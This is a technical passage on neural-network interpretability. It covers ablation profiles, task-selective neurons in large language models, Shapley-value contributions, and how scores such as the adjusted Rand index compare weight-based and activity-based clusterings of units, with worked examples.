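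Later work with similar networks supports the idea that the clusters perform shared computations. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* describes a cluster whose removal harmed performance only on tasks with a delayed response. In two of these tasks, removing the cluster disrupted the network's activity when the network had to respond, but not while the stimulus was present. Removing a cluster shows whether it is necessary for a task. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* adds a test of whether a cluster is sufficient, which is to silence every other cluster and measure what it can do alone.

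Task variance does not measure which stimuli a unit responds to. Two units can have the same profile across tasks even if one responds to stimuli on the left and the other to stimuli on the right. For this reason, units in the same cluster of the 20-task network could have different incoming and outgoing weights. A method that groups units by similar connections could well separate them, even if both groupings were perfectly accurate.

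The clusters also depend on the activation function, which turns a unit's total input into its activity. The researchers trained 256 networks with various settings. Among those that learned all 20 tasks, over 80% of the networks with no upper limit on unit activity had more than five clusters. About 80% of those whose unit activity levelled off had two, the fewest the method allowed. Saha and colleagues found a similar contrast for two unrelated tasks. In a network with no upper limit on unit activity, 74% of units specialised in one of the tasks, compared with 30% in a network using tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. In the tanh network, the team could separate the tasks only by using combinations of units.

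### Ablation profiles

Ablation profiles like those of the digit network form a table with a row for each unit and a column for each task. Units with similar rows go in the same cluster. The rows can also represent groups of units instead of single units.

There are several ways to remove a unit. Zero ablation sets its activation to zero. This does little harm in the digit networks described earlier, whose units often output zero anyway. But if a unit's activation normally stays around 5, later layers have never received a zero from it, and some of the damage may come from that unusual value rather than from the loss of the unit's information. Mean ablation replaces the activation with the unit's average over many inputs, which removes information about the current input but keeps the activation at its usual level. It can still create combinations of activations that never normally occur.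 Counterfactual ablation uses the unit's activation on a different input that has a different correct answer.

Lesions can also affect more than one aspect of performance. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* lesions clusters in networks trained on five choice tasks and records how many trials the network completes separately from its accuracy on those trials. Counting only correct trials would not distinguish a cluster needed for making any choice from one needed for choosing well.

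Whether two units look alike can depend on the list of tasks used to compare them. Suppose that removing one unit lowers accuracy on addition by 20 points and has no effect on multiplication, while removing another does the reverse. If the list has a single column for arithmetic, with equal numbers of both kinds of problem, removing either unit lowers accuracy by 10 points, so the units look identical. Separate columns for addition and multiplication would show that each unit affects a different task.

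Researchers can't always tell in advance how finely to divide the tasks, because a list that seems natural to a person may be too coarse for some of a network's units and too fine for others. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) clusters prompts without task labels. In three language models, every cluster contained prompts from only one task, but many contained only one variant of it. Three variants of arithmetic fell into separate clusters in a Llama model, for example, while other clusters combined several variants of the same task.

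Neurons can also be grouped without a task list. Lu and Ester (2019), in *Checking Functional Modularity in DNN by Biclustering Task-Specific Hidden Neurons*, estimated how much each hidden neuron contributed to the prediction for each input, then grouped neurons and inputs at the same time. Inputs in the same group had features in common even though the method used no labels, and ablation showed that the groups of neurons mattered for telling inputs apart. The result still depends on which inputs the researcher supplies.

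### Task-selective neurons in language models

Removing millions of neurons one at a time and testing each removal on dozens of tasks would take too long, so researchers studying large language models often estimate the effects first and remove only the neurons with the largest estimates. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning.

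Each task consists of pairs of prompts with a small difference that changes the right answer, such as "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =". For each neuron, Han and colleagues calculated

$$a_i = \big(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i^{\text{alternative}}\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation and $M$ is how strongly the model favours the original answer over the alternative one. A neuron gets a high score only if it responds differently to the two prompts and the answer is sensitive to it. They added up the scores over all the pairs in a task and selected the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

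They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons selected for both, divided by the number selected for at least one. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, which means that two tasks shared roughly 23% of their selected neurons within a domain and about 6% across domains. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.05%, so tasks in different domains still shared some 60 times as many neurons as expected by chance.

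The separation between domains also weakens as more neurons are selected. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap between them for the top 0.05% of neurons, but 1.4 times for the top 5%. Some of this fall is inevitable because larger sets overlap more, but it also suggests that only the highest-scoring neurons are very specialised.

Han and colleagues then tested the neurons by counterfactual ablation, replacing the activations of neurons selected for one task while the model did another. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were not. Ablating language neurons had the most selective effect, lowering accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 points on tasks in other domains. The difference was smallest for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9 points within the domain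 and 2.0 points outside it, and was not statistically significant.

In one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, they compared three ways of removing the same neurons. These are the average falls in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain, in percentage points:

| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
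| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

With all three ablation methods, ablating the neurons did more damage inside their own domain than outside it, but the sizes of the effects were much less stable. Counterfactual ablation does the most damage because it pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer instead of just removing information. Formal reasoning seems more fragile than language under counterfactual ablation, but less fragile under zero ablation. Anyone who clusters ablation profiles from different studies should first check that the studies ablated units in the same way.

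Similar wording within a domain doesn't seem to explain the result. When Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by neuron overlap, the clusters matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, compared with at most 0.39 when the tasks were clustered by sentence similarity. However, these clusters group tasks rather than neurons. A neuron could be on the lists for several tasks, and most were on none, so the study doesn't partition the units or compare a partition with the weights.

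### Activity and causal contribution

Ablation profiles are needed only if a unit's activity is a poor guide to what it contributes. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) tested whether it is by removing many combinations of units. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's result fairly among its members.

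Imagine adding the units of a network one by one, in some order $R$, and recording how much the output changes when unit $i$ joins. If $S_i(R)$ is the set of units that joined before it and $v$ is the output with a given set of units, the Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders of the $N$ units:

$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

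The values always add up to the difference between the output of the whole network and its output with no units. There are too many orders to try, so Fakhar and colleagues used a random sample. They also calculated the values separately at each moment, so that each unit's contribution over time can be compared with its activity.

The first experiment fed 30 sine waves into one artificial neuron. When the neuron added them, each wave's contribution was identical to the wave. When it doubled the sum, each contribution doubled in size but kept its shape. When it passed the sum through tanh, the contributions changed shape, because the effect of each input then depended on the others. For example, adding 1 to a total of 0 raises tanh by 0.76, but adding 1 to a total of 2 raises it by only 0.03.

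The next experiment used an echo state network, a recurrent network whose hidden units have random, fixed connections to each other, so that training adjusts only the weights from those units to the output. It had 36 hidden units and predicted a chaotic series of numbers. Across units, the correlation between activity and contribution ranged from positive through zero to negative. The units at the two extremes and one in the middle had very similar activity but very different contributions. Another unit's activity was almost flat, staying between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet its contribution was large. Covariance without normalisation would give that unit a similarity near zero with every other unit, so a clustering algorithm would have little basis for assigning it to any particular cluster.

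The output weights partly explain the mismatch between activity and contribution. The unit with the largest output weight varied little in activity but a lot in contribution, and the unit with the smallest showed the reverse. This pattern held in 50 repetitions with different random starts. A second network, with 100 hidden units and a different task, also showed a mismatch.

How much this proves depends on how contribution is defined. The output of the 36-unit network is a weighted sum of activations, so a unit's contribution could also be defined as its activation times its output weight, which would follow its activity perfectly. Shapley values differ because removing units changes how the remaining ones behave. Fakhar and colleagues also retrained the output weights after each removal to keep the network stable, although they report that this didn't affect the pattern. Their result is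 therefore about what happens when units are missing, which is what matters for ablation. They did not cluster the units, so it isn't known how different the two partitions would have been.

In a follow-up, *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) calculated each neuron's Shapley value for each digit in a digit classifier. These values form an ablation profile that accounts for combinations of neurons. They compared the profiles of digits instead of neurons and found that 4 and 9, which look alike, relied on the most similar sets of neurons. They also compared each neuron's importance with the average size of its weights. The correlation was close to zero in networks with up to 50 hidden neurons trained without a penalty on weights, but high with an L1 penalty. The earlier finding that weight size helps predict the damage from ablation may therefore depend on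 how a network was trained and how much spare capacity it has.

### Redundancy, sampled data and small changes

As in the digit network, a near-zero loss from ablating a unit can mean either that the unit does nothing or that other units can replace it. Shapley values separate these cases. If a network gets an answer right as long as either of two units works, each unit gets half the credit, because each is essential when the other is already missing.

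Redundancy of this kind may also occur in Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 experts (blocks of neurons, of which the model uses only some for each piece of text). Dixit and colleagues removed the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic, and accuracy on school maths problems fell by only 14% from about 65%. They suggest that some of these experts are redundant, but others may just do little. Removing a group of suspected substitutes together can show whether they replace one another, but 256 experts form 32,640 pairs and far too many larger groups to test them all.

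Activity can help find possible near-copies of a unit, because they are active on the same inputs. In the networks that Lange and colleagues trained, dropout raised Q sharply, apparently by making units near-copies of each other. A high Q for activity may therefore indicate redundant units rather than separate functions.

Correlations depend on the mix of inputs, as in the earlier example of paired digits, and the effect can be large with single digits too. If one unit is active only on 4s and another only on 9s, each always at the same strength, their correlation is −0.11 on a test set with equal numbers of all ten digits and −1 on a set with only 4s and 9s. Lange and colleagues use the absolute value of the correlation, so the pair would count as almost unrelated on the first set and as similar as two units can be on the second. Repeating the clustering on different samples of inputs, including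 some with a different balance of classes, would reveal partitions that depend on the mix.

Gradients describe only small changes. If the total input to a tanh neuron is 3, its output is 0.995 and its gradient is about 0.01. Removing an input that supplies the whole 3 lowers the output to zero, but the gradient predicts a drop of only about 0.03. An input can therefore look unimportant because the neuron is near its limit, even when the output would be zero without it. Han and colleagues' scores have this weakness because they multiply a gradient by a difference in activation that may be large. Their ablations confirm that the selected neurons matter as a group, but can't show that each neuron on a list belongs there or find important neurons that the scores missed.

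## Measuring whether two groupings agree

Clustering the same units by weights and again by activity or effect produces two partitions, and a researcher then needs to measure how closely they agree. The standard scores are based on which units share a cluster rather than on the cluster labels, because the numbering is arbitrary and cluster 1 in one partition may be cluster 4 in the other. Each score can be misleading, and some of the reasons show up even in a network with four hidden units.

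### A network with two correct groupings

The network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which vary independently and are never negative. Its four hidden units and two outputs are

$$h_1=h_2=x_1,\qquad h_3=h_4=x_2,\qquad y_1=h_1+h_3,\qquad y_2=h_2+h_4$$

This takes eight connections, each with a weight of 1.

Units $h_1$ and $h_2$ both copy $x_1$, so they always have the same activation, while $h_1$ and $h_3$ are uncorrelated. Clustering by activity gives $\{h_1,h_2\}$ and $\{h_3,h_4\}$. But $h_1$ and $h_3$ both feed $y_1$ and have no effect on $y_2$, so clustering by influence on the outputs gives $\{h_1,h_3\}$ and $\{h_2,h_4\}$. Both groupings are correct, but no two units are together in both.

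### Three scores

All three scores start from a table with a row for each cluster in the first partition and a column for each cluster in the second. The entry $n_{km}$ is the number of units in both cluster $k$ of the first partition and cluster $m$ of the second. In the example, the table is two by two and every entry is 1.

The adjusted Rand index counts pairs of units. If $a_k$ and $b_m$ are the cluster sizes in the two partitions, $N$ is the number of units, and $\binom{n}{2}=n(n-1)/2$ is the number of pairs among $n$ units, then

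$$\text{ARI}=\frac{\sum_{k,m}\binom{n_{km}}{2}-E}{\tfrac12\Big[\sum_k\binom{a_k}{2}+\sum_m\binom{b_m}{2}\Big]-E},\qquad E=\frac{\sum_k\binom{a_k}{2}\sum_m\binom{b_m}{2}}{\binom{N}{2}}$$

Here $E$ is the average number of pairs that would be together in both partitions after randomly shuffling the units among clusters of the same sizes. Each partition in the example puts two of the six possible pairs together, so $E = 2\times2/6 = 2/3$. The partitions have no pair in common, so the index is $(0-2/3)/(2-2/3) = -0.5$.

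Normalised mutual information measures how much a unit's cluster in one partition reveals about its cluster in the other:

$$I=\sum_{k,m}\frac{n_{km}}{N}\log\frac{N\,n_{km}}{a_k b_m},\qquad \text{NMI}=\frac{2I}{H_A+H_B},\qquad H_A=-\sum_k\frac{a_k}{N}\log\frac{a_k}{N}$$

The entropy $H_A$ is the uncertainty about which cluster a random unit belongs to in the first partition, and $H_B$ is the same for the second. In the example, every term of the mutual information $I$ contains the factor $\log\big(4\times1/(2\times2)\big)=\log 1=0$, so $I$ is 0.

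Element-centric similarity, which Gates, Wood and colleagues (2017) introduced in *On comparing clusterings*, scores each unit separately and then takes the average. The full method uses random walks so that it can handle overlapping and nested clusters. For ordinary partitions it reduces to a simple ratio. If $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the clusters that contain unit $i$, its score is

$$S_i=\frac{|A_i\cap B_i|}{\max(|A_i|,|B_i|)}$$

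The two clusters containing $h_1$ have two units each and share only $h_1$, so $h_1$ scores 0.5. Every other unit also scores 0.5.

These numbers need to be compared with chance. Four units can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so a randomly chosen split matches the activity split one time in three.

| Score | Activity split against influence split | Average for a random split into pairs |
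|---|---|---|
| Adjusted Rand index | −0.5 | 0 |
| Normalised mutual information | 0 | 0.33 |
| Element-centric similarity | 0.5 | 0.67 |

The element-centric similarity of 0.5 is below chance, although it could be mistaken for partial agreement. A random split would give the adjusted Rand index of −0.5 two times in three, so that value isn't evidence of strong disagreement. It also depends on the small number of units. With 16 copies of each hidden unit, the two groupings would cut across each other in the same way, but the index would be −0.016. In a layer of realistic size, an index near zero therefore doesn't show whether a grouping is meaningless or captures a different, real property of the units.

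### Unequal sizes and different numbers of clusters

The scores can also disagree with one another. The table shows four invented cases, each with two partitions of a layer of 64 units.

| The two partitions | Adjusted Rand | NMI | Element-centric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cluster of 48, but the other 16 units form clusters of 4 with no pair in common | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Clusters of 56 and 8 in each, with no unit in both small clusters | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
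| Four clusters of 16, against 64 clusters of one unit | 0 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Four clusters of 16, against 16 clusters of 4 nested inside them | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Large clusters dominate the adjusted Rand index because the number of pairs in a cluster grows with the square of its size. The cluster of 48 contains 1,128 pairs, while the four small clusters contain 24 in total. Leaving out the 48 units would lower the index from 0.95 to −0.25. The problem is also visible in the element-centric scores of individual units, since 48 units score 1 and 16 score 0.25. A neural network could easily have such a large cluster, made up of units that do almost nothing. Lange and colleagues, for example, put units with no similarity to any other into a separate "unused" cluster.

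Element-centric similarity can also be misleading when cluster sizes are unequal. Two partitions with clusters of 56 and 8 units score 0.68 even if their small clusters share no units, but random partitions with these sizes average 0.70. Gates and colleagues consider it a virtue that shuffled partitions still score above zero, because the number and sizes of the clusters still match. But matching sizes don't show whether the same units are grouped together, so the score is useful for that question only when compared with its chance value.

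Normalised mutual information favours partitions with many clusters. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, point out that a partition with every unit in its own cluster is uninformative about any other partition, yet has the highest possible mutual information with it. Dividing by the average entropy reduces the score, but only to 0.5 in the table. Gates and colleagues compared a fixed partition of 1,024 items into 32 clusters with random partitions, and the score rose when the random partitions had more clusters.

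There are two ways to correct this. Adjusted mutual information subtracts the average score of shuffled partitions. Reduced mutual information subtracts the information contained in the table of overlaps, which removes the entire score when each cluster contains only one unit. Jerdee and colleagues used these scores to rank clustering algorithms on artificial networks with known groups, and the two corrections gave similar results. Under the uncorrected score, an algorithm that found far too many groups often ranked highest.

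Nested partitions cause the opposite problem. In the last row of the table, each small cluster lies entirely inside a large one, but the adjusted Rand index is only 0.28. This matters when comparing weight-based and function-based clusterings, because Filan and colleagues used 12 clusters while the method of Lange and colleagues rarely found more than six. If 12 equal clusters fitted perfectly inside six larger ones, the index would be only about 0.63.

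Dividing the mutual information by the entropy of only one partition shows whether one partition is nested inside the other. In the table, the small clusters completely determine the large ones, so the score in that direction is 1. The large clusters provide half the information needed to identify the small ones, so the score in the other direction is 0.5. This division worsens the bias towards many clusters, so Jerdee and colleagues recommend it only with reduced mutual information.

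### Clustering the weights of the small network

The weight graph of the four-unit network is a ring of eight points, in the order $x_1, h_1, y_1, h_3, x_2, h_4, y_2, h_2$. Every line has weight 1 and every point has degree 2.

The activity split divides the ring into $\{x_1,h_1,h_2,y_1\}$ and $\{x_2,h_3,h_4,y_2\}$. It cuts two lines, $h_3$–$y_1$ and $h_2$–$y_2$, and each half has a volume of 8, so the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. The influence split divides the ring into $\{x_1,h_1,h_3,y_1\}$ and $\{x_2,h_2,h_4,y_2\}$. It cuts $x_1$–$h_2$ and $x_2$–$h_3$, and its n-cut is also 0.5.

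The four ways to cut the ring into equal halves tie for the best score. Two give the activity split and two give the influence split. The remaining way to pair the hidden units, $\{h_1,h_4\}$ and $\{h_2,h_3\}$, requires cutting four lines and has an n-cut of at least 1. The weights therefore rule out one of the three possible groupings but don't distinguish between the other two.

Rescaling breaks the tie without changing what the network computes. If every weight into the hidden units is doubled and every weight out of them is halved, each hidden activation doubles, and $y_1$ is still $0.5\times2x_1+0.5\times2x_2=x_1+x_2$. In the graph, each input now has a degree of 4, each hidden unit 2.5 and each output 1, so each half of the ring has a volume of 4 + 2.5 + 2.5 + 1 = 10. The activity split crosses two outgoing lines with a total weight of 1, so its n-cut is 1/10 + 1/10 = 0.2. The influence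 split crosses two incoming lines with a total weight of 4, so its n-cut is 4/10 + 4/10 = 0.8. Halving the incoming weights and doubling the outgoing ones instead swaps the two n-cuts.

| Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | N-cut of activity split | N-cut of influence split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Multiplying the incoming weights by $c$ and dividing the outgoing ones by $c$ gives n-cuts of $1/(1+c^2)$ and $c^2/(1+c^2)$. This rescaling changes neither the correlations between units nor the damage from removing them. The adjusted Rand index between the weight-based and activity-based partitions can therefore go from 1 to −0.5 without any change in the network's behaviour.

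Filan and colleagues encountered this freedom when they trained networks to have low n-cuts, because training could lower the score by rescaling units without making the network more modular. After each training step, they rescaled every hidden unit so that the squares of its incoming weights and bias added up to 2. Under this rule, the small network has n-cuts of 1/3 for the activity split and 2/3 for the influence split, but applying the same rule to outgoing weights would swap the two numbers. A fixed convention makes networks comparable but doesn't show which grouping is right, so it is worth checking whether a different convention gives the same partition.

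### The same ablations, scored two ways

Function-based partitions of the small network also depend on how a researcher measures the effect of removing a unit. If each input averages 1, removing $h_1$ lowers $y_1$ by 1 on average and does not change $y_2$. A researcher could instead test one input at a time, setting it to 1 and the other to 0, and add up the decreases in both outputs.

| Unit removed | Loss in $y_1$ | Loss in $y_2$ | Loss with only $x_1$ on | Loss with only $x_2$ on |
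|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $h_3$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $h_4$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Scoring each output separately groups $h_1$ with $h_3$, which is the influence split. Scoring each input separately groups $h_1$ with $h_2$, which is the activity split, even though the researcher removed the same units from the same network. Scoring each combination of input and output would give every unit a loss in a different column, so no two units would be more alike than any other two.

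### Why a graph can have several good partitions

Ties and near-ties are common in large graphs too. In *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) consider a graph made of $k$ weakly linked groups of similar size. Merging two of the groups lowers the modularity score Q by at most $2/k^2$, or 0.014 for 12 groups. If the 12 groups form a chain, each of the 11 links between neighbours may or may not be a border between clusters, which gives $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ partitions made of whole groups. Graphs with more links between groups have more such partitions. Many of them score almost as well as the best one, so near-ties become more of a problem as a graph becomes more modular.

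The partition with the highest score isn't always the most sensible. For a ring of 24 tightly linked groups of five points, giving each group its own cluster scores 0.8674, but merging neighbouring groups in pairs scores 0.8712.

Near-ties matter because partitions with similar scores can differ in their largest clusters. In a 482-point network representing a bacterium's metabolism, Good and colleagues found that the two largest clusters accounted for almost half of the difference between high-scoring partitions. They expect other scoring rules to have the same weakness. The tied n-cuts of the four-unit network are a simple example.

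An algorithm that returns one partition shows none of this, and repeated runs may show only part of it. On the bacterial network, the average density of clusters varied less than half as much between runs of the Louvain algorithm as between runs of simulated annealing, a slower random search. Wang's ten clusterings of GPT-2 all used Louvain, so their good agreement may overstate how clearly the weights support one partition.

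### When a partition doesn't match outside labels

Researchers who cluster social networks often check the result against known facts about the members. *Community detection in networks* (2014) did this for a collection of networks and several popular algorithms, and the match was poor for all of them. A poor match does not necessarily mean that the algorithms failed.

Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, argue that a low agreement score between a network's labels and the clusters an algorithm finds doesn't by itself show that the algorithm is at fault. The score can also be low because the labels have nothing to do with the links, because the labels and the clusters reflect different aspects of the network, or because the network has no groups to find.

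The main example is a friendship network of 34 karate club members who split into two factions after a dispute. Researchers often treat the factions as the correct grouping. Under one standard statistical model, the factions are a good partition, but a division into leaders and followers is even better. Under a version of the model that allows for members having different numbers of friends, the best partition is closer to the factions. If the only recorded fact had been who the club's officers were, the first model would have looked better, even though the friendships were the same.

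Peel and colleagues also prove that links alone can't always identify the true groups, because different processes with different groups can produce the same network. In a comparison between weights and function, the function-based groups take the place of the factions. If an algorithm returned the activity split for the four-unit network and a researcher checked it against the influence split, the index would be −0.5 and the algorithm would seem to have failed, even though no partition of that graph has a lower n-cut.

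### Controls for a comparison

To interpret an adjusted Rand index of 0.3 between a weight-based and an activity-based partition, a researcher needs to know how consistent each method's own partitions are. K-means starts from random centres, so weight-based clusters can vary between runs. Filan and colleagues increased the number of starts from 10 to 100 for the large ImageNet networks, whose clusters were less stable. To check the activity-based partition, the researcher can cluster the units separately on two halves of the test images. If the index between those two partitions is only 0.35, then 0.3 is about as much agreement with the weight-based partition as one could expect. If it is 0.9, the weights and the activity group the units differently.

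Scores for individual units can separate these cases further. Gates and colleagues used k-means to cluster 1,797 images of handwritten digits 100 times. Some 3s and 8s were grouped with different images from run to run, while some 1s and 9s were grouped with the same wrong images nearly every time. In a neural network, a unit is evidence of a real disagreement between methods if each method groups it consistently but with different partners. If its partners change when a researcher repeats one method, it is weak evidence of anything.

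Retraining a network with a new random seed produces units that have no counterparts in the original, so researchers can't score the agreement between partitions of the two networks. They can instead compare the weight-based and function-based groupings within each network and report how much the scores vary across networks.

Random groups show how much agreement chance would produce. They should match the real clusters in size and in the number of units from each layer, which a researcher can arrange by shuffling cluster labels only among units of the same layer. For example, if both methods only separate the first hidden layer from the second, their partitions agree perfectly and score 1. Shuffling labels across the whole network would lower the score to around zero, making the original agreement look impressive. Shuffling within layers leaves the partitions unchanged, so they still score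 1, which shows that the agreement comes entirely from the layers.

A related test by Peel and colleagues doesn't require clustering the weights. It takes a set of labels and measures how compactly a model can describe a network's links if the chance of a link depends only on the labels at its two ends. It then checks whether the real labels give a more compact description than shuffled labels with the same group sizes. In a network of friendships at a law firm, four of the five recorded attributes of the lawyers passed this test at the usual 5% level. With function-based clusters as the labels and a model suited to weighted links, the same test could show whether function is related to the weights even when the best weight-based partition reflects something else. A significant result shows only that a relationship exists, and that relationship may be weak.

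Clustering an untrained network with the same layout shows how much two methods agree before any learning. They can agree because of how they work. For instance, input sensitivity in the first hidden layer comes partly from the incoming weights, so it should partly agree with any method that groups units by those weights, even when the weights are random. For this reason, Lange and colleagues used 500 untrained networks as a baseline. They compared partitions only within the same layer of the same network. Training also changes the size of the weights, which can itself affect the clusters. To control for this, a researcher can shuffle the trained weights within each layer, run the shuffled network on the same images, and repeat both clusterings.

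## What comparisons in trained networks have found

Lange and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of cluster membership in trained networks, but it covers only function-based clusterings. Researchers who grouped the same units by weights and by activity mostly asked which groups were more useful.

### Activity against effect

Lange and colleagues trained 270 digit classifiers, nine for each of 30 settings. The settings varied the strength of an L2 penalty, an L1 penalty or dropout, from very mild to so strong that some networks barely learned. They discarded the 21 networks that classified fewer than 80% of new images correctly, leaving 249 to compare with a baseline of 500 untrained networks.

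In each hidden layer, the researchers clustered the units once with each of their eight measures, then scored all 28 pairs of clusterings with element-centric similarity. Clusterings by upstream measures usually agreed well with each other, and so did clusterings by downstream measures, but upstream and downstream clusterings agreed little. Other agreement scores showed the same pattern. The researchers had expected all eight clusterings to be broadly consistent.

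They attribute the disagreement entirely to the choice of measure, since each score compares clusterings of the same layer in the same network. This is slightly too strong, because their search for clusters makes random choices and could give different clusters if run twice with the same measure. But the same search produced good agreement within each family, so its randomness can't explain the gap between families.

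Part of this pattern was present before training. The downstream clusterings already agreed with each other in untrained networks, while the upstream ones agreed only after training. Training also slightly narrowed the gap between the families.

The agreement between downstream measures in untrained networks is mostly a matter of arithmetic. Let $w_{ci}$ be the weight from unit $i$ in the last hidden layer to the output for digit $c$, and $p_c$ the probability that the network gives that digit. With cross-entropy loss, the second derivative on one image is

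$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}=\sum_c p_c\,w_{ci}w_{cj}-\Big(\sum_c p_c\,w_{ci}\Big)\Big(\sum_c p_c\,w_{cj}\Big)$$

An untrained network gives each digit a probability of about 1/10. The first sum is then about a tenth of the sum that defines output sensitivity, and with random weights the subtracted product is usually smaller. The two measures start out nearly the same, so their agreement is little evidence of what a network has learned.

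Agreement between clusterings also depended strongly on the training settings, though the averages do not show this. With weak penalties or little dropout, even the upstream clusterings agreed little with each other, and their agreement rose as the penalties or dropout increased. Dropout probably had this effect because it creates near-copies of units, which any upstream measure will group together. With a strong L1 penalty, the upstream and downstream clusterings agreed moderately, but only when the downstream measures were unnormalised. Perhaps both were then separating the units still in use from those the penalty had nearly switched off.

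The modularity scores also surprised Lange and colleagues, who had predicted that dropout would lower Q, an L2 penalty would hardly change it and an L1 penalty would raise it. Dropout raised Q the most, especially for upstream measures in the first hidden layer. The L2 penalty also raised it, and the L1 penalty had a weaker effect than expected. The number of clusters changed little, so the higher scores came from sharper contrast between clusters.

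In the last hidden layer, output sensitivity depends only on outgoing weights. Comparing clusters based on output sensitivity with clusters based on correlated activity in that layer would therefore be the closest these results come to a comparison with weights, though it would cover only one aspect of them. But the published scores average over both hidden layers, so they don't isolate that case. The networks were also small, and Lange and colleagues doubt whether classifying digits has a meaningfully modular solution.

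### Weights against activity in image classifiers

Hod and colleagues grouped units both by weights and by function in small digit classifiers, mid-sized VGG convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and three large networks that others had trained on ImageNet.

Hod and colleagues used the same weight graph as Filan and colleagues. In their activity graph, the weight of a line was the squared rank correlation between two units' activations, recorded before the network replaced negative totals with zero. The activity graph is much denser because it can join any two units. They ran spectral clustering on both graphs, once for the whole network and once layer by layer. They asked for 16 clusters in the smaller networks and 32 in the large ones, then divided any cluster that spanned several layers into one group per layer.

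They compared each group with 19 random sets of the same number of units from the same layer, using two kinds of test. In the lesion test, they disabled the group and measured the fall in accuracy. In the visualisation test, they adjusted the pixels of an image to maximise the group's total activation. A high total suggests that the units respond to related features, since one image can excite them all.

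Two numbers summarise each test. The Fisher statistic is based on how each group ranks against its random sets. If $p_i$ is the group's percentile, with low values for the most important or most excitable groups, then for $n$ groups

$$F=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i$$

Chance gives about 0.98. A group that beats all 19 random sets has a percentile of 1/40, so the highest possible value is 3.69. The effect measure is the average of $2x/(x+\mu)$, where $x$ is a group's result and $\mu$ is the average for its random sets. It equals 1 if the groups are no different from random ones, and 1.33 means that a typical group scores about twice as high as its random sets.

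| Network | Graph and scope | Lesion: Fisher | Lesion: effect | Visualisation: Fisher | Visualisation: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Weights, whole network | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.46 | 0.87 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Weights, by layer | 1.15 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Activity, whole network | 1.40 | 0.93 | 2.34 | 1.33 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Activity, by layer | 1.56 | 0.96 | 2.67 | 1.38 |
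| VGG-16, ImageNet | Weights, whole network | 2.54 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.04 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Weights, by layer | 2.15 | 1.17 | 1.90 | 1.08 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Activity, whole network | 1.89 | 1.13 | 1.82 | 1.07 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Activity, by layer | 1.66 | 1.06 | 1.85 | 1.06 |

All of these Fisher statistics are significantly above chance except the visualisation result for weights clustered by layer on CIFAR-10. Grouping units by their weights therefore finds sets of units that matter, without running any images through the network.

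In the top row, the lesion Fisher statistic is above chance even though the effect is below 1, because a few outstanding groups raise the statistic more than many poor ones lower it. Some of the weight-based groups in the CIFAR-10 networks were unusually important, but lesioning the typical group did only about half as much damage as lesioning a random set.

Hod and colleagues saw no clear difference in quality between weight-based and activity-based groups, which is fair for their results as a whole. In the lesion test, weight-based groups did better on VGG-16 and the fully connected digit classifiers, and activity-based groups did better on the small convolutional ones. But on CIFAR-10, activity-based groups were far ahead in the visualisation test, and they stayed ahead with 8 or 12 clusters instead of 16. The test may favour them, since units whose activity rises and falls together should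 be easier to excite with one image. Even so, in the small convolutional digit classifiers, activity-based groups were harder to excite than random sets, with effects of about 0.93.

The groups rarely corresponded to classes. On VGG-16, disabling a group tended to harm classes more evenly than disabling a random set of units did. The main exception was again on CIFAR-10, where some weight-based groups mattered much more to some classes than to others. The Fisher statistic for this unevenness was 2.12 when the whole network was clustered by weights and 0.97 when it was clustered by activity.

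### Equal quality and equal membership

Identical groups would have the same scores, apart from chance variation in the random sets. The large score differences on CIFAR-10 therefore imply that the two methods grouped the units differently there, though they don't show by how much. Groups with equal scores may be the same or different. In the four-unit network, splitting the units by activity and by influence gives equally good groups, but no two units are grouped together in both splits.

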